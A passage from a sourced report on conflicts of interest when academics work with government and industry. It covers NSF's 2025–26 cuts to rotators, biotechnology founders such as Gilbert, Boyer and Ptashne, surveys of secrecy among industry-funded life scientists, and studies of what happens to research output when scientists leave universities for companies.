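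For years NSF did not require annual evaluations of rotators, though it rated its own executives every year. Lerner reported that NSF began asking for performance plans in 2011. Until then, a professor could run a division for several years without a formal assessment by NSF or, presumably, the university.

NSF solved the supervision problem while shrinking the program. On May 9, 2025, its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, announced in *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) that NSF would cut its temporary staff from 368 to about 70. It would not renew appointments when they expired, and it would move rotators out of senior executive posts within 30 days. The remaining positions would go to the administration's priorities, such as artificial intelligence and nuclear energy, and to rotators in key leadership roles. The 368 included temporary federal employees as well as rotators,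 so the common description of this as a cut from nearly 400 rotators to 70 overstates how many rotators there were.

Government Executive (2025) reported in July that NSF also planned to go from one executive for every 17 other employees to one for every 30. That same month, 149 members of the staff union had written to Congress to warn about the cuts.

By March 2026 NSF had about 1,300 employees, a number that Cheatham himself called "too low" (McKenzie, Zhang and Taylor 2026, *FYI science policy news*). The same report described a major reduction in the use of rotators but gave no count of those remaining. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang 2026) reported in May that career employees headed seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post was vacant. Four assistant directors, three of them from universities, remained to provide scientific leadership. An NSF spokesperson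 told Zhang that outsiders no longer supervised federal employees.

The restructuring removed one conflict but put rotators under another kind of pressure. Cheatham told NSF's governing board in February 2026 that managers had looked for temporary staff whose skills "would support administration priorities" and had not renewed appointments where there was "not a good match". Most rotators whose terms ended this way had a university post to return to, unlike many of the temporary federal employees. But a professor who wanted to stay at NSF now had a reason to work on what the administration favored.

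Outside scrutiny of the program may also weaken. NSF's inspector general reports to Congress and to the governing board, and the White House fired all the board's members in April 2026.

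## Case histories: professors who founded biotechnology companies

The biologists who founded biotechnology companies in the 1970s owned part of those companies, while the professors at Los Alamos and the summer visitors to Bell Labs had no ownership stake in the organizations they worked for. A rotator at NSF could usually deal with a conflict of interest by handing a proposal to a colleague, but a founder with shares had a financial interest in almost anything his own laboratory might discover.

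The companies relied on recombinant DNA, a technique for moving a gene from one organism into another. Bacteria that receive the human gene for insulin, for example, can make human insulin in bulk. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford worked out a practical method in 1973. For several years hardly anyone outside universities could use it, so investors who wanted to make drugs this way had to go to professors. "All this technology was only found in universities," Philip Sharp, a biologist at MIT, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Built the Biotech Industry in Cambridge, Then Let It Go*.

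Universities soon saw a chance to earn money too. Umemura (2025), in *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics*, points to two changes in 1980. The Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically modified organisms, and Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which encouraged universities to patent and license discoveries from federally funded research.

### Walter Gilbert and Biogen

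Gilbert was a theoretical physicist at Harvard who took up biology in 1960, after his friend James Watson showed him an experiment. In the mid-1970s he found a fast way to read the sequence of chemical units in DNA, for which he shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His group then tried to make bacteria produce insulin.

In *Oral History Interview with Walter Gilbert* (Karasik, 2012), Gilbert says the idea for Biogen came from two venture capitalists who had invested a little in Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and wanted a second company in the field. The investors found Sharp, Sharp brought in Gilbert, and the two met with ten European scientists. They started the company in 1978 with $750,000, and the scientists chose Gilbert to chair their scientific board. Some of the money paid for research in board members' own laboratories, including Charles Weissmann's work in Zurich on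 interferon, a protein that many people hoped would cure cancer. Gilbert did not say whether his Harvard laboratory received any.

Gilbert became Biogen's chief executive in 1981 and tried to keep teaching. In March 1982 he announced that he would give up his tenured professorship at the end of the year. In *Coming to Grips With Biotechnology*, Henry Rosovsky, the dean of the faculty, told Joseph that a professor could be a company's director but "cannot become an operating officer." Gilbert did not dispute the rule, saying, "You can't do both at once."

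He remained a senior fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows, which supports young scholars, and The Harvard Crimson reported that he did not finish his research at the university until the summer of 1984. Apparently, he still had research under way there for about two years while he headed a company and was no longer a Harvard professor. It is unclear who paid for that work or who owned the results.

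Gilbert took Biogen public, and by his account its staff grew from about 40 to 400 while he ran it. The company was also losing money, about $14 million by analysts' estimates. In December 1984 he resigned as chairman and chief executive, saying it was time for new management, but stayed on the company's board and scientific board, according to *Biogen*, a notice in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet.

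Early in 1985 Gilbert said that he might return to Harvard but had no formal offer. Richard Losick, who chaired the department of cellular and developmental biology, said there were many questions about what Gilbert would need and what Harvard could offer. Paul Martin, a dean, said that Harvard had no standard procedure for offering tenure again to someone who had resigned, and that any appointment would need the president's approval. Harvard rehired Gilbert with tenure that year. In 1987 it gave him a University professorship, its highest faculty rank (Yoo, *Gilbert Plans New Company*). By then he was also chairing the department Losick had chaired.

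That year Gilbert was raising money for a new company, Genome Corporation, which would sequence all human DNA and charge drug companies for access to the data. He estimated that the job would take 300 scientists ten years and cost $300 million. He told Yoo that he would only advise the company and take no part in its daily operations. The stock market crashed that October, venture capital became scarce, and the company never started.

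### Whether Gilbert was ever on leave

Walter Gilbert seems not to have been on leave while he ran Biogen. Joseph describes him as teaching and running the company at the same time, and Yoo attributes his resignation to Harvard's rule that professors could spend only one day a week on outside work. Neither mentions a leave. Their explanations are compatible, since a chief executive would break both the rule Joseph cites and the one-day limit.

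The two-year limit on leaves cannot have forced him to resign his professorship, because he had been chief executive for only about a year when he announced his resignation. But a leave would just have postponed the choice between the university and the company, since he stayed in charge until the end of 1984, well over three years in all.

Gilbert's memory of the dates is less reliable than reports from the time. In 2012 he told Karasik that he became chief executive in mid-1980, then that he ran the company from mid-1981 to mid-1985. December 1984 is the better date for his departure, because the Crimson reported it within weeks. A Science News interview also lists him as chief executive from 1981 to 1984.

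Because Gilbert had resigned, he could return only if the department, the dean and the president agreed to take him back. They did, whereas Walt Rostow had needed MIT's agreement to return and had not received it.

### The 1983 license

Gilbert's group at Harvard had developed a way to make bacteria secrete a protein such as insulin. Until then, manufacturers had to destroy the bacteria to get the protein out. Harvard patented the process, and in 1983 it announced that it had given Biogen an exclusive license. Abramowitz reported in *Harvard, Biogen Conclude New Genetics Agreement* that Biogen would pay a minimum annual royalty as well as royalties on sales.

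By then Gilbert had left the faculty and was Biogen's chairman, but Harvard had promised Biogen the license in 1978, when it applied for the patent. Gilbert was at that time a Harvard professor, an inventor of the process and a founder of Biogen. He owed it to Harvard to seek a good price or the widest possible use of the discovery, but as a founder he wanted Biogen to get exclusive rights cheaply. He was probably also the person at Harvard who best understood what the process was worth. Abramowitz does not say who negotiated for Harvard in 1978 or mention any recusal.

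Harvard's officials had a reasonable case for giving Biogen an exclusive license. They argued that a company would not spend money developing a process that its rivals could copy. Biogen also agreed to pay the legal costs of the patent, which grew because the University of California had filed for a similar one and fought over it until about 1982. Stephen Atkinson, who ran Harvard's patent committee, guessed that they came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Harvard could take the license back if Biogen did not develop the invention satisfactorily. Harvard had granted about eight biotechnology licenses and all were exclusive, so this one was not a special favor to Gilbert, although officials kept saying that they preferred non-exclusive licenses.

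Harvard handled a technique developed by another professor, the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne, differently. It refused an exclusive license to two companies, one of which he advised, and a year later was inviting about 200 firms to take non-exclusive licenses. Atkinson said that much of Ptashne's technology was already widely known, so no company needed special encouragement. Timing may explain the difference just as well. Harvard made its promise to Biogen before it had any procedure for such cases, and it decided about Ptashne's technique after a public dispute over his company.

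The weakest part of the Biogen deal was its secrecy. Harvard and Biogen refused to disclose the financial terms, so outsiders could not check whether Harvard had got a fair price from a company one of its own professors had helped found. Abramowitz reported a belief that Harvard might have earned more from a non-exclusive license.

### Herbert Boyer and Genentech

Boyer also co-founded a company but kept his university post. Early in 1976 Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist in his twenties, telephoned him to ask for a meeting. They each put in $500 and formed Genentech that April. Boyer became a vice president and a director, while Swanson ran the company.

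The title of vice president might have been a problem under Harvard's rule. Joseph found that no one at Berkeley was supposed to be a company director and a full professor at once, but Boyer was both at San Francisco, another campus of the University of California.

Genentech had no laboratory of its own for its first two years. It paid for research at a hospital near Los Angeles and, under a contract with the university, in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF. Researchers paid by the company worked there beside students and young scientists funded by public grants. Colleagues complained that a public laboratory was serving private profit, and that people had become careful about what they told each other because an idea mentioned in a corridor might end up at the company. In an oral history years later, Boyer recalled that the criticism had made him anxious and depressed.

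Some of the criticism probably came from rivalry. Another group at UCSF was racing Genentech to make insulin and later took money from the drug company Eli Lilly. William Rutter, a leader of that group and chair of the biochemistry department, co-founded his own company, Chiron, in 1981. The complaints may still have been right, but not all the critics were trying to keep business out of the university.

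The strongest complaint was about the shared laboratory, and Genentech answered it in 1978 by opening its own laboratory in South San Francisco, which put the company and the university in separate buildings. Boyer kept his professorship until he retired in 1991.

Stanford and the University of California handled Boyer's most valuable invention better than Harvard handled Gilbert's. They owned the patent on the method that he and Cohen had developed. Boyer's company, Genentech, asked for an exclusive license and did not get it. From 1981 the universities licensed the method to any company for a modest annual fee and a royalty. Hundreds signed up, and Genentech paid on the same terms as its competitors.

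Genentech went public on October 14, 1980. *The Beginnings*, a chapter on the company's early history, calls the offering one of the most successful ever. By the end of the day Boyer's stake was worth more than $60 million. Few professors have been as financially independent. He could have quarreled with UCSF or Genentech without losing his livelihood, but he could not easily be neutral about research that affected Genentech's share price.

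### The growth-hormone dispute

Children whose bodies make too little growth hormone stay very short. In the 1970s doctors treated them with growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of dead people. This hormone was scarce, so a company that could make it in bacteria had a ready market.

Peter Seeburg, a young German researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, helped to isolate a DNA copy of the growth hormone gene. Late in 1978 he moved to Genentech, which was working on the same hormone. Around midnight on New Year's Eve he went back to his old laboratory and took samples, including the growth hormone DNA. In 1979 Genentech announced that it had made the hormone in bacteria, and its scientists published the method in *Nature*.

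The University of California obtained a patent on the gene in 1982. Genentech began selling the hormone in 1985, and in 1990 the university sued for infringement. At the trial in 1999, Seeburg, by then a director at a Max Planck institute in Heidelberg, testified that Genentech's team had used the DNA from UCSF and that the *Nature* paper had concealed this. David Goeddel, who had led the work at Genentech, denied it and said the company had made its own DNA. The jury could not agree on infringement. That November Genentech settled for $200 million without admitting wrongdoing, and $50 million went toward a new research building for UCSF.

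Seeburg's testimony is more credible because it damaged his own reputation. But he was also a named inventor on the university's patent, so he stood to share in any money the university won. Without the original samples, it is hard to tell whether his account or Goeddel's is correct.

Nobody denied that the samples had left the university. Scientists who changed laboratories often took material they had made, and Seeburg had done much of the work on this gene. If he had gone to another university, Goodman might have complained, but probably nobody would have sued. At Los Alamos, reviewers checked each report before anyone could take it home. UCSF had no comparable check on the samples researchers took with them, and the company that received these had good reason not to ask where they came from.

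The dispute also shows that a resignation can leave a university's claims unresolved. Seeburg had left his university job and owed it no working time, so he had no conflict of commitment, but the university still had a claim on the materials he had taken and on what he had learned there. Even by patenting the gene, it could not take back his knowledge of which experiments had failed, which may have been worth as much to Genentech as the DNA.

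### Harvard's 1980 decision

In the spring of 1980, when Harvard was looking for money, Ptashne was trying to start a company. His laboratory had developed a gene-splicing technique that could be used to make interferon, according to Time's *Research vs. profit at Harvard*. Harvard would lend its name to the search for investors and license its patents on his work to the company. In return it would get a minority of the shares and a royalty, without investing any money.

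The Harvard Crimson's *The Ptashne Fiasco* gives the fullest account of what followed. President Bok said the plan had reached him "with some momentum." Over the summer he consulted professors individually and set up a committee. In the autumn the university's lawyer, Daniel Steiner, sent the faculty a nine-page memo entitled "Technology Transfer at Harvard University," which set out the proposal and its pros and cons without naming Ptashne. Many professors already knew that the proposal concerned him, and the omission made them suspicious.

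Harvard's faculty discussed the plan in late October, about two weeks after Genentech's shares went on sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *No DNA deal* lists the professors' fears that business would make research secretive, distract scholars from their duties and draw students into lucrative fields. Others thought Harvard was favoring Ptashne, since it had not helped Gilbert start Biogen. Somebody would also have to choose between professors who brought similar proposals. The Harvard Crimson's *Of Professors and Money* (1980) warned that the faculty might start judging candidates for tenure by their business success.

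Peter Lange, a political scientist on the Faculty Council, noticed a contradiction in the administration's case. Harvard's officials sometimes described the company as autonomous, with Harvard as only a minority shareholder, and at other times stressed Harvard's influence over how the company shared knowledge. I think this was the most damaging objection.

Harvard's shares could protect academic values only if Harvard had real influence over the company, and it would then have to answer for how the company treated Ptashne's students and colleagues.

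In November Bok announced that Harvard would not take part. He feared that the plan would mix academic work with financial goals, but he thought the obstacles could be overcome. He left open a deal in which Harvard would take a share of a company's profits but own no stock. The Harvard Crimson's editorial writers pointed out that Harvard would still profit from a professor's company under such a deal.

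Ptashne, who was then chairing his department at Harvard, started Genetics Institute anyway that autumn with private investors and his colleague Tom Maniatis. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ptashne DNA Firm Requests Lab Space*, the company soon asked to rent a laboratory for 18 months in a hospital affiliated with Harvard's medical school. Genetics Institute had a professional president, Gabriel Schmergel, so neither professor had to run it. Maniatis stayed at Harvard and served on the company's boards for 17 years.

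Genetics Institute went ahead without Harvard, and Ptashne still had a conflict of interest. But by refusing to become a shareholder, Harvard avoided having the same conflict a few years later, when it had to decide who could use his technique. As a shareholder, it would have lost money by licensing the company's rivals.

Harvard gradually changed its position on investing in research companies. In 1988 it set out to raise $30 million to start companies based on medical research, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Harvard Has Controversial Scheme to Fund Research*. Administrators said there was no conflict because Harvard would not choose the investments. The university's *Principles Governing Commercial Activities* now allow it to hold shares in a research venture if the academic benefits "clearly outweigh the risks."

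### Resigning, staying or founding with the university

Defenders of close ties argue that universities would lose more by keeping industry out. Edward Penhoet, a Berkeley biochemist, told Joseph that contact between universities and industry was vital to science. When he co-founded Chiron, he asked Berkeley to make him an adjunct professor, and gave up tenure and part of his salary so he could work in both places. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told The Harvard Crimson that advising companies showed professors what doctors needed and how a discovery became a treatment. Gilbert said that about a quarter of the young researchers he trained took jobs in industry, so his contacts helped them.

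Gilbert also defended patents, the part of the business that critics most disliked. He told Karasik that an inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent, and that no company would pay for a clinical trial if a rival could then copy the drug. Biogen's early work led to an interferon drug and a hepatitis B vaccine.

These are good arguments for letting professors advise companies and letting universities license their patents, but they don't show that a professor should run a company while teaching or that the university should own part of it. Founders also brought less research back to their universities than the defenders suggest. After returning to Harvard, Gilbert worked on molecular evolution, which he said had no connection with biotechnology companies. He thought their research involved "no profound knowledge of how the world works."

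Resigning was the cleanest way to deal with Gilbert's conflict of commitment between Harvard and Biogen, because Harvard no longer owed his students his time. But he resigned four years too late to affect the promise of the license, and Harvard lost a Nobel laureate for three years.

Staying at the university worked well when somebody else ran the company and the company had its own laboratory. Sharp helped found Biogen with Gilbert and advised it for decades, but never left MIT, where professors could consult for one day a week. He and Gilbert had similar financial interests in the company, and the main difference was that Gilbert became its chief executive. Staying worked worst for Boyer, because Genentech operated inside his university laboratory for its first two years.

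Founding a company with the university as a partner looks like the worst option, though Harvard never tried it with Ptashne. A dean who has to decide whether a professor is neglecting students, or whether a graduate student can publish a result, should not also have to consider the value of the university's shares in the professor's company. Holding the shares through an arm's-length fund reduces this problem, but the university still gains when the company does well.

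On this evidence, the best arrangement is the one Ptashne ended up with. The professor stays at the university, outsiders run the company in its own building, and the university licenses the patents without owning shares. Someone other than the professor still has to negotiate the license, and the arrangement does little to help students who can't tell whether a project serves their education or their adviser's company. Gilbert himself told Joseph that the exploitation of students was harder to deal with than other conflicts because it could be hidden.

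### Why famous cases mislead

Harvard rehired Gilbert because he was an eminent scientist. "Nobel Prize winning scientists are always nice to have around," Martin said in 1985. An ordinary associate professor who resigned in 1982 to run a struggling company could not have counted on a tenured post three years later. Schmergel said that some untenured professors who advised his company joined it full-time after their universities had turned them down for tenure, and they presumably could not go back.

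Accounts of even a famous case differ on basic facts. A later Harvard Crimson article says Gilbert left Harvard in 1978 and returned in 1987, though he was away for only three years. A reader relying on those dates could easily conclude that he had overstayed a leave. The newspaper's recent history of biotechnology in Cambridge says the faculty voted to forbid the Ptashne plan, but its 1981 account says Bok made the decision and the Corporation approved it. The Scientist's *Did Harvard Abandon Ethic for Dollars* dates the decision to 1981, a year late.

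The Ptashne case also misled people at the time. Steiner's memo had presented one company as an example of technology transfer in general, so many professors came to think every license carried the same dangers. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor of technology and public policy, regretted that the faculty had settled general questions through a particular case. Some administrators worried that professors would become less willing to report inventions that Harvard could patent.

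Investors had started several hundred biotechnology companies by 1982, and one of Joseph's sources expected the larger ones to absorb the smaller ones. Professors who lost money and time in companies that failed have left few oral histories, so it is hard to know how their universities treated them.

Lawsuits distort the record in a similar way. The growth-hormone case became public because the drug earned enough to justify nine years of litigation. If it had failed, the university would have had little reason to sue, and few people outside the two laboratories would know that Seeburg had gone back for the samples.

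## Surveys: secrecy among university scientists with industry ties

The growth-hormone trial recorded two scientists' conflicting memories, but it could not show how often university scientists with company ties kept something secret. David Blumenthal, a physician who headed a health policy center at Harvard, began asking them in 1985. Over the next two decades he, the health policy researcher Eric Campbell and their colleagues sent questionnaires to thousands of American life scientists, most of whom had never founded a company or testified in court.

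### Trade secrets and the choice of projects

Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed over 1,200 faculty members at 40 major universities for *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986). Biotechnology researchers with industry funding were much more likely than colleagues in the field without it to say that their research had produced trade secrets (information kept secret to protect its commercial value) and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects.

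In *Industry Funds Sway Researchers' Aims, Says Harvard Study*, an article in The Harvard Crimson, Harris gives the secrecy figures as 12 percent for industry-funded researchers and 3 percent for the rest. Harris loosely describes the 12 percent as people who keep their results secret, but the survey question was about trade secrets, and a scientist can have one trade secret and publish everything else. Harris also reports that industry-funded researchers were four times as likely to let commercial applications redirect their projects, and that a quarter of them felt constrained by their sponsors' concerns.

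Secrecy looks more common in the companies' answers. The Pink Sheet reported that in a survey of 106 biotechnology firms published the same year, 41 percent of those supporting university research had obtained at least one trade secret from it. This need not contradict the professors' answers, because a firm could fund several laboratories and needed a trade secret from only one to be counted.

Harvard scientists told Harris that industry money did not affect them. One was Howard Goodman, from whose UCSF laboratory Seeburg had taken the growth-hormone samples. Goodman now ran a ten-year research project at Massachusetts General Hospital with $50 million from the German chemical company Hoechst, and he said Hoechst did not influence what his group studied. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may have been right. Most of the industry-funded professors in Blumenthal's survey reported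 no trade secrets.

### Delays and refusals

In 1995 the group surveyed just over 2,000 life scientists at the 50 most research-intensive American universities. Krimsky (2018), a Tufts University scholar who studied conflicts of interest, summarizes a newspaper report of the results on secrecy. Just under a fifth of those who answered, more than 410 scientists, had delayed publishing by over six months at least once in the previous three years. Nine percent had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists.

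Of the scientists who had delayed publishing, 28 percent did so to hold back undesired results. That is about 115 people, or 5 percent of all respondents. The share is small, but these delays seem more worrying than those for patents. A patent delay can end once lawyers file the application, but a disappointing result may never be published.

Sponsors were not always the cause of long delays. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, a review that Campbell's group published in *Issues in Science and Technology* about its surveys, reports that companies commonly demand 30 to 90 days to check a paper before it is submitted. A delay of more than six months therefore needs some further explanation, such as a patent dispute or a scientist's own wish to stay ahead. Even so, in the group's later survey of geneticists and other life scientists, those with industry research funding were significantly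 more likely to delay publication that long to allow for commercialization.

That later survey, from 2000, covered the 100 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. Campbell and his colleagues asked about requests for information, data or materials behind published papers. Among geneticists who had made such requests, 47 percent had been refused at least once in three years, but only 12 percent of all the geneticists admitted refusing anyone.

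HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002) reports that scientists granted about 90 percent of requests, which can be consistent with the 47 percent. If each request has a 10 percent chance of being refused, a scientist who makes six requests has a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of at least one refusal. The 12 percent may also be accurate if a few laboratories with popular materials did most of the refusing. But people probably remember other scientists' refusals better than their own.

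The reported rate of secrecy also depends heavily on how the question defines withholding. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), which appears to draw on the same survey, gives a response rate of 64.5 percent. About 30 percent of the geneticists had kept results from other academics before publication. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that Blumenthal later counted 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists as withholding data, and *Codifying Collegiality* traces those figures to the 2000 survey too. So the rate among geneticists in 2000 could be 12, 30 or 44 percent, and comparing the 12 percent with the 9 percent from 1995 does not show that refusals were rising.

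### Reasons that had nothing to do with industry

Geneticists who had withheld results before publication mostly did so to protect future publications. *Sharing in Science* reports that 75 percent of them called their students' ability to publish a very important reason, 67 percent cited their own ability to publish as very important, and only 21 percent said the same of agreements with industry sponsors. Among all the geneticists, about 6 percent had withheld results largely because of a sponsor, and about 20 percent largely to protect their own publications.

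The scientists may have overstated these reasons a little, since protecting a student sounds better than protecting a company. But their fear of competitors was realistic. Of the geneticists who had shared unpublished work, 35 percent said someone had then "scooped" them by publishing first, and 15 percent said sharing had compromised a student's work.

More than two-thirds said that the extra effort was at least moderately important in decisions about sharing unpublished results. Scientists have to clean up the data first and sometimes protect patients' privacy, and grants seldom pay for the time. Twenty-eight percent doubted that other scientists would share in return. *Codifying Collegiality* treats this as a conflict between public and private interest, because science as a whole gains from sharing while the individual bears most of the burden.

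Secrecy also grew in fields with very different ties to business. *For money or glory?* (2009) compared surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists over 30 years and found that secrecy had increased, particularly among the biologists. Commercial biotechnology could explain the larger increase in biology, but experimental biology may also have become more competitive over the same years.

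### Whether the kind of tie mattered

Companies supported the research of 70 percent of the geneticists in *Sharing in Science*, through funding such as grants or gifts. Thirty-five percent had ties from which they could profit personally, such as consulting, owning part of a company or sitting on its board, and nearly all of this group also had industry research support.

| Geneticists' answers | No industry ties | Ties with possible personal gain |
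|---|---|---|
| Usually or always held back at professional conferences | 12% | 19% |
| Held back from scientists in industry | 16% | 34% |
| Someone scooped them after they shared | 28% | 40% |
| Sharing got in the way of commercializing their work | 2% | 7% |
| Sharing led to publications | 43% | 60% |
| Sharing made otherwise impossible research possible | 31% | 41% |

Scientists who had only research support fell in between on the first two rows, at 15 and 29 percent. Research money thus seems to have affected academics' openness little, and personal stakes somewhat more. Blumenthal's analysis also linked withholding to industry relationships that went beyond research funding. Still, about four in five geneticists with a personal stake did not usually hold back at conferences.

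The gap in secrecy was widest toward scientists in industry, which makes sense because a professor who advises one company has reason to be careful around its rivals. The last two rows are harder to explain by secrecy. Geneticists with personal stakes gained more from sharing and also got scooped more often, perhaps because they worked in more active research areas or had more to share.

Attitudes and behavior did not match well. Geneticists with and without industry ties reported the same willingness to share with other academics, so asking professors whether they believe in openness would have missed the difference in behavior. About 91 percent agreed that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but 51 percent also agreed that they should keep their newest findings secret.

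### Productivity and the share of industry money

In the 1995 survey, faculty with industry funding had published an average of 14.6 articles in three years, compared with 10.1 for faculty without it. But professors who drew more than two-thirds of their research money from industry published less than those who drew a smaller share.

Companies with that much control may have steered professors toward work that nobody could publish. But professors who publish less may also lose public grants and come to depend on companies. Hanna Hottenrott, an economist at KU Leuven, and a colleague studied 678 professors at 46 German institutions. Those who got a larger share of their funding from industry published fewer and weaker papers in the following years, while other inventors cited their patents more. Because these differences appeared after the funding, it is somewhat more likely that the money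 affected the work, though professors already in decline could show the same pattern.

*Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011) also links industry sponsorship to secrecy, among German academics. Of those with industry sponsors, 41 percent reported partial or full secrecy, against 7 percent of those with other outside sponsors. With other factors held constant, a 10 percent increase in the industry share of sponsorship was associated with a 4.4 percentage point higher chance of delay or secrecy. The gap between the two groups is much wider than the one among American geneticists, possibly because the German question was about restrictions on publishing and the American one was about habits.

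### The survey of 2007

*Participation of Academic Scientists in Relationships with Industry* (Zinner, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, 2009) repeated the measurements of 1985 and 1995. The researchers mailed questionnaires to 3,080 life scientists, and 74 percent of those eligible replied. Nearly 53 percent had some relationship with industry, most often as consultants, paid speakers, grant holders or scientific advisers.

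According to Darren Zinner of Brandeis University's Heller School, the share of faculty with industry research funding fell from 28 percent in 1995 to 20 percent in 2006. Campbell thought that stricter university rules and public suspicion might explain the fall. The NIH budget had also doubled, so professors may have needed industry funding less.

Scientists with industry funding were still more likely to report trade secrets and delays of over six months. But since 1985 the rates of patenting and trade secrecy had more than doubled among scientists without such funding, which makes the comparison between the two groups harder to interpret. If universities had encouraged everyone to think commercially, the gap between the groups would understate industry's effect. But if competition had made everyone more secretive, industry would be less to blame.

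Scientists with industry ties also published more, in better journals. Zinner thought it more likely that companies sought out productive scientists than that company money had made them productive. Secrecy could also come before the industry tie, since a professor who already guards results may be more comfortable signing a company's contract. Each survey collected answers only once, so the surveys cannot show whether a professor became more secretive after taking the money.

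### Professors on leave, and computing

These surveys covered grants, gifts, consulting, shares and board seats, but not leaves of absence. In 1995, nearly 60 percent of the scientists had consulted for industry in the previous three years, and only about a quarter of them called it a major source of extra income. Most of these consultants probably gave a company a few days' advice while working full-time for the university. A professor on leave works for the company every day and normally signs its confidentiality terms as an employee.

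The surveys also tend to miss the people with the closest ties. Gilbert would not have been on Harvard's faculty list in 1983, and a professor on leave in California may never open a questionnaire mailed to an office in Massachusetts. I would therefore treat the survey rates as low estimates for professors on leave, though I don't know how low.

Hardly any of these respondents were computer scientists, and Blumenthal's group was reluctant to generalize from the biological sciences, according to Times Higher Education's *Gag on lab talk among friends*. The closest evidence is a 2003 survey by Christine Vogeli and her colleagues of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at 50 universities, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports that 23 percent said they had been refused information,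 data, materials or programming connected with published research. But as trainees, few of them would have held a company post.

Geneticists' reasons for not sharing may not apply to computing. Copying code takes almost no effort compared with growing and shipping a cell line, so effort is a weaker reason to refuse. But a rival can often use a published computing method immediately, without years of clinical trials, so a company has more reason to restrict it.

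### What reaches the university

Most geneticists surveyed in *Sharing in Science* never withheld anything from the students and postdoctoral researchers in their own department, the only group for which this was true. A returning professor's own laboratory is therefore likely to learn the most from the leave, while colleagues elsewhere wait for a publication that may come late.

Even those students may not be free to use what they learn. In a 1985 survey of 693 trainees at six universities, 34 percent of those whose advisers had industry support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists, and they had published less than their peers. Powledge reported in *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* that most of the trainees nevertheless thought the benefits of industry money outweighed the risks. They may have given more weight to their current stipends than to papers they might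 later fail to write.

For professors who consult or take grants, the figures suggest that most knowledge still circulates, but a minority of results come out months late or not at all. A university can limit these delays by setting a maximum before a professor signs with a company. Campbell's group examined the conflict-of-interest policies of the 100 universities with the most NIH money in 1998, and only 12 percent of the policies set a maximum delay.

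## Career data: what happens to research when academics move

Blumenthal's surveys could not show whether company money had made scientists productive or companies had picked scientists who were already productive. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by tracking the same people's publications, patents and jobs for years, but selection effects make even good records hard to interpret.

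### The selection effect in numbers

In an invented example, some biologists leave their universities for companies and others stay. Before the move, each leaver publishes 6 papers a year and each stayer publishes 4. Afterwards, the leavers publish 5 each and the stayers still publish 4.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers with stayers, after the move | 5 − 4 | +1 paper a year |
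| Change among leavers with change among stayers | (5 − 6) − (4 − 4) | −1 |
| Leavers with what they would have published anyway, if that was 7 | 5 − 7 | −2 |

In the first line, companies look good for research only because they hired people who were already ahead. The second line uses what economists call difference-in-differences, which removes any gap from before the move and any change that affected everyone, such as a general rise in publishing. The result is correct only if the leavers would otherwise have changed as the stayers did. If their laboratories were growing and they were heading for 7 papers, the move reduced their output by 2.

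The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the leavers' grants were running out and they would have published 5 papers anyway, the move did not reduce their output, but the second line still gives −1. Nobody can observe what a leaver would have published by staying, so every study needs a substitute for it.

### Life scientists who went to companies

Academics who leave do tend to have stronger records before they go. In *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, Stuart and Ding (2006) found that university life scientists with more publications and patents were more likely to found a biotechnology company or join the scientific board of a new one. Scientists who worked close to colleagues already involved in business were also more likely to do so, a difference that publication counts would not capture.

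Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the most productive biologists of the early biotechnology years, whom they called stars and identified by the genetic sequences they had reported. The stars brought valuable new knowledge to companies by working directly with company scientists. Papers that stars wrote with or for companies were cited more than their other papers. Comparing papers by the same person rules out differences in ability as the explanation, but stars may have taken their most promising projects to companies. Toole and Czarnitzki note in *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry* that Zucker and Darby also warned that transferring knowledge this way takes a good deal of scientists' time and energy.

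Andrew Toole and Dirk Czarnitzki, who also worked on the survey of secrecy among German academics, tried to measure that cost in 2007. They used the Small Business Innovation Research program, which the US government set up in 1982 to support research at small companies. The scientist who leads a funded project must spend at least 51 percent of their working time at the company, so a professor who leads one has to take leave, cut back to a part-time university post or resign.

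They looked for scientists who had led an NIH research grant at a university or other nonprofit institution and later led a small-business grant at a company. They found 213 between 1983 and 1996 and had usable records for 89. For comparison, they drew other NIH-funded researchers at random and kept 444.

Before they moved, the 89 scientists published 25.9 percent more papers a year than their peers, or about half a paper more. After joining a company, they published 16.7 percent fewer papers than before. The second estimate uses only the leavers' own records and accounts for lasting differences between scientists and for the usual course of a career, in which output rises for about twenty years and then falls. It does not show whether a particular scientist would have published 7 papers or 5 without the move.

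Combining the two estimates puts the leavers about 5 percent above their peers even after the move (1.259 × 0.833 ≈ 1.05), so a comparison made only after the move would miss their loss. The figure is rough because the estimates come from different models, but it resembles the invented example.

In the same paper, Toole and Czarnitzki describe the loss from each departure as 25.9 percent fewer papers a year, but they measured that gap between departing scientists and their peers before anyone left. The university loses that many papers only if the scientist leaves for good and the university immediately hires an average peer. Toole and Czarnitzki applied the 25.9 percent figure to the companies that American universities spun off between 1994 and 2004, assuming one departing scientist and 18.44 lost years of academic work for each company. The estimated loss equaled 86 percent of what MIT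 published over the same period, or 59 percent with the 16.7 percent figure. They called these estimates exploratory, and they counted spin-offs in every field, not just biology.

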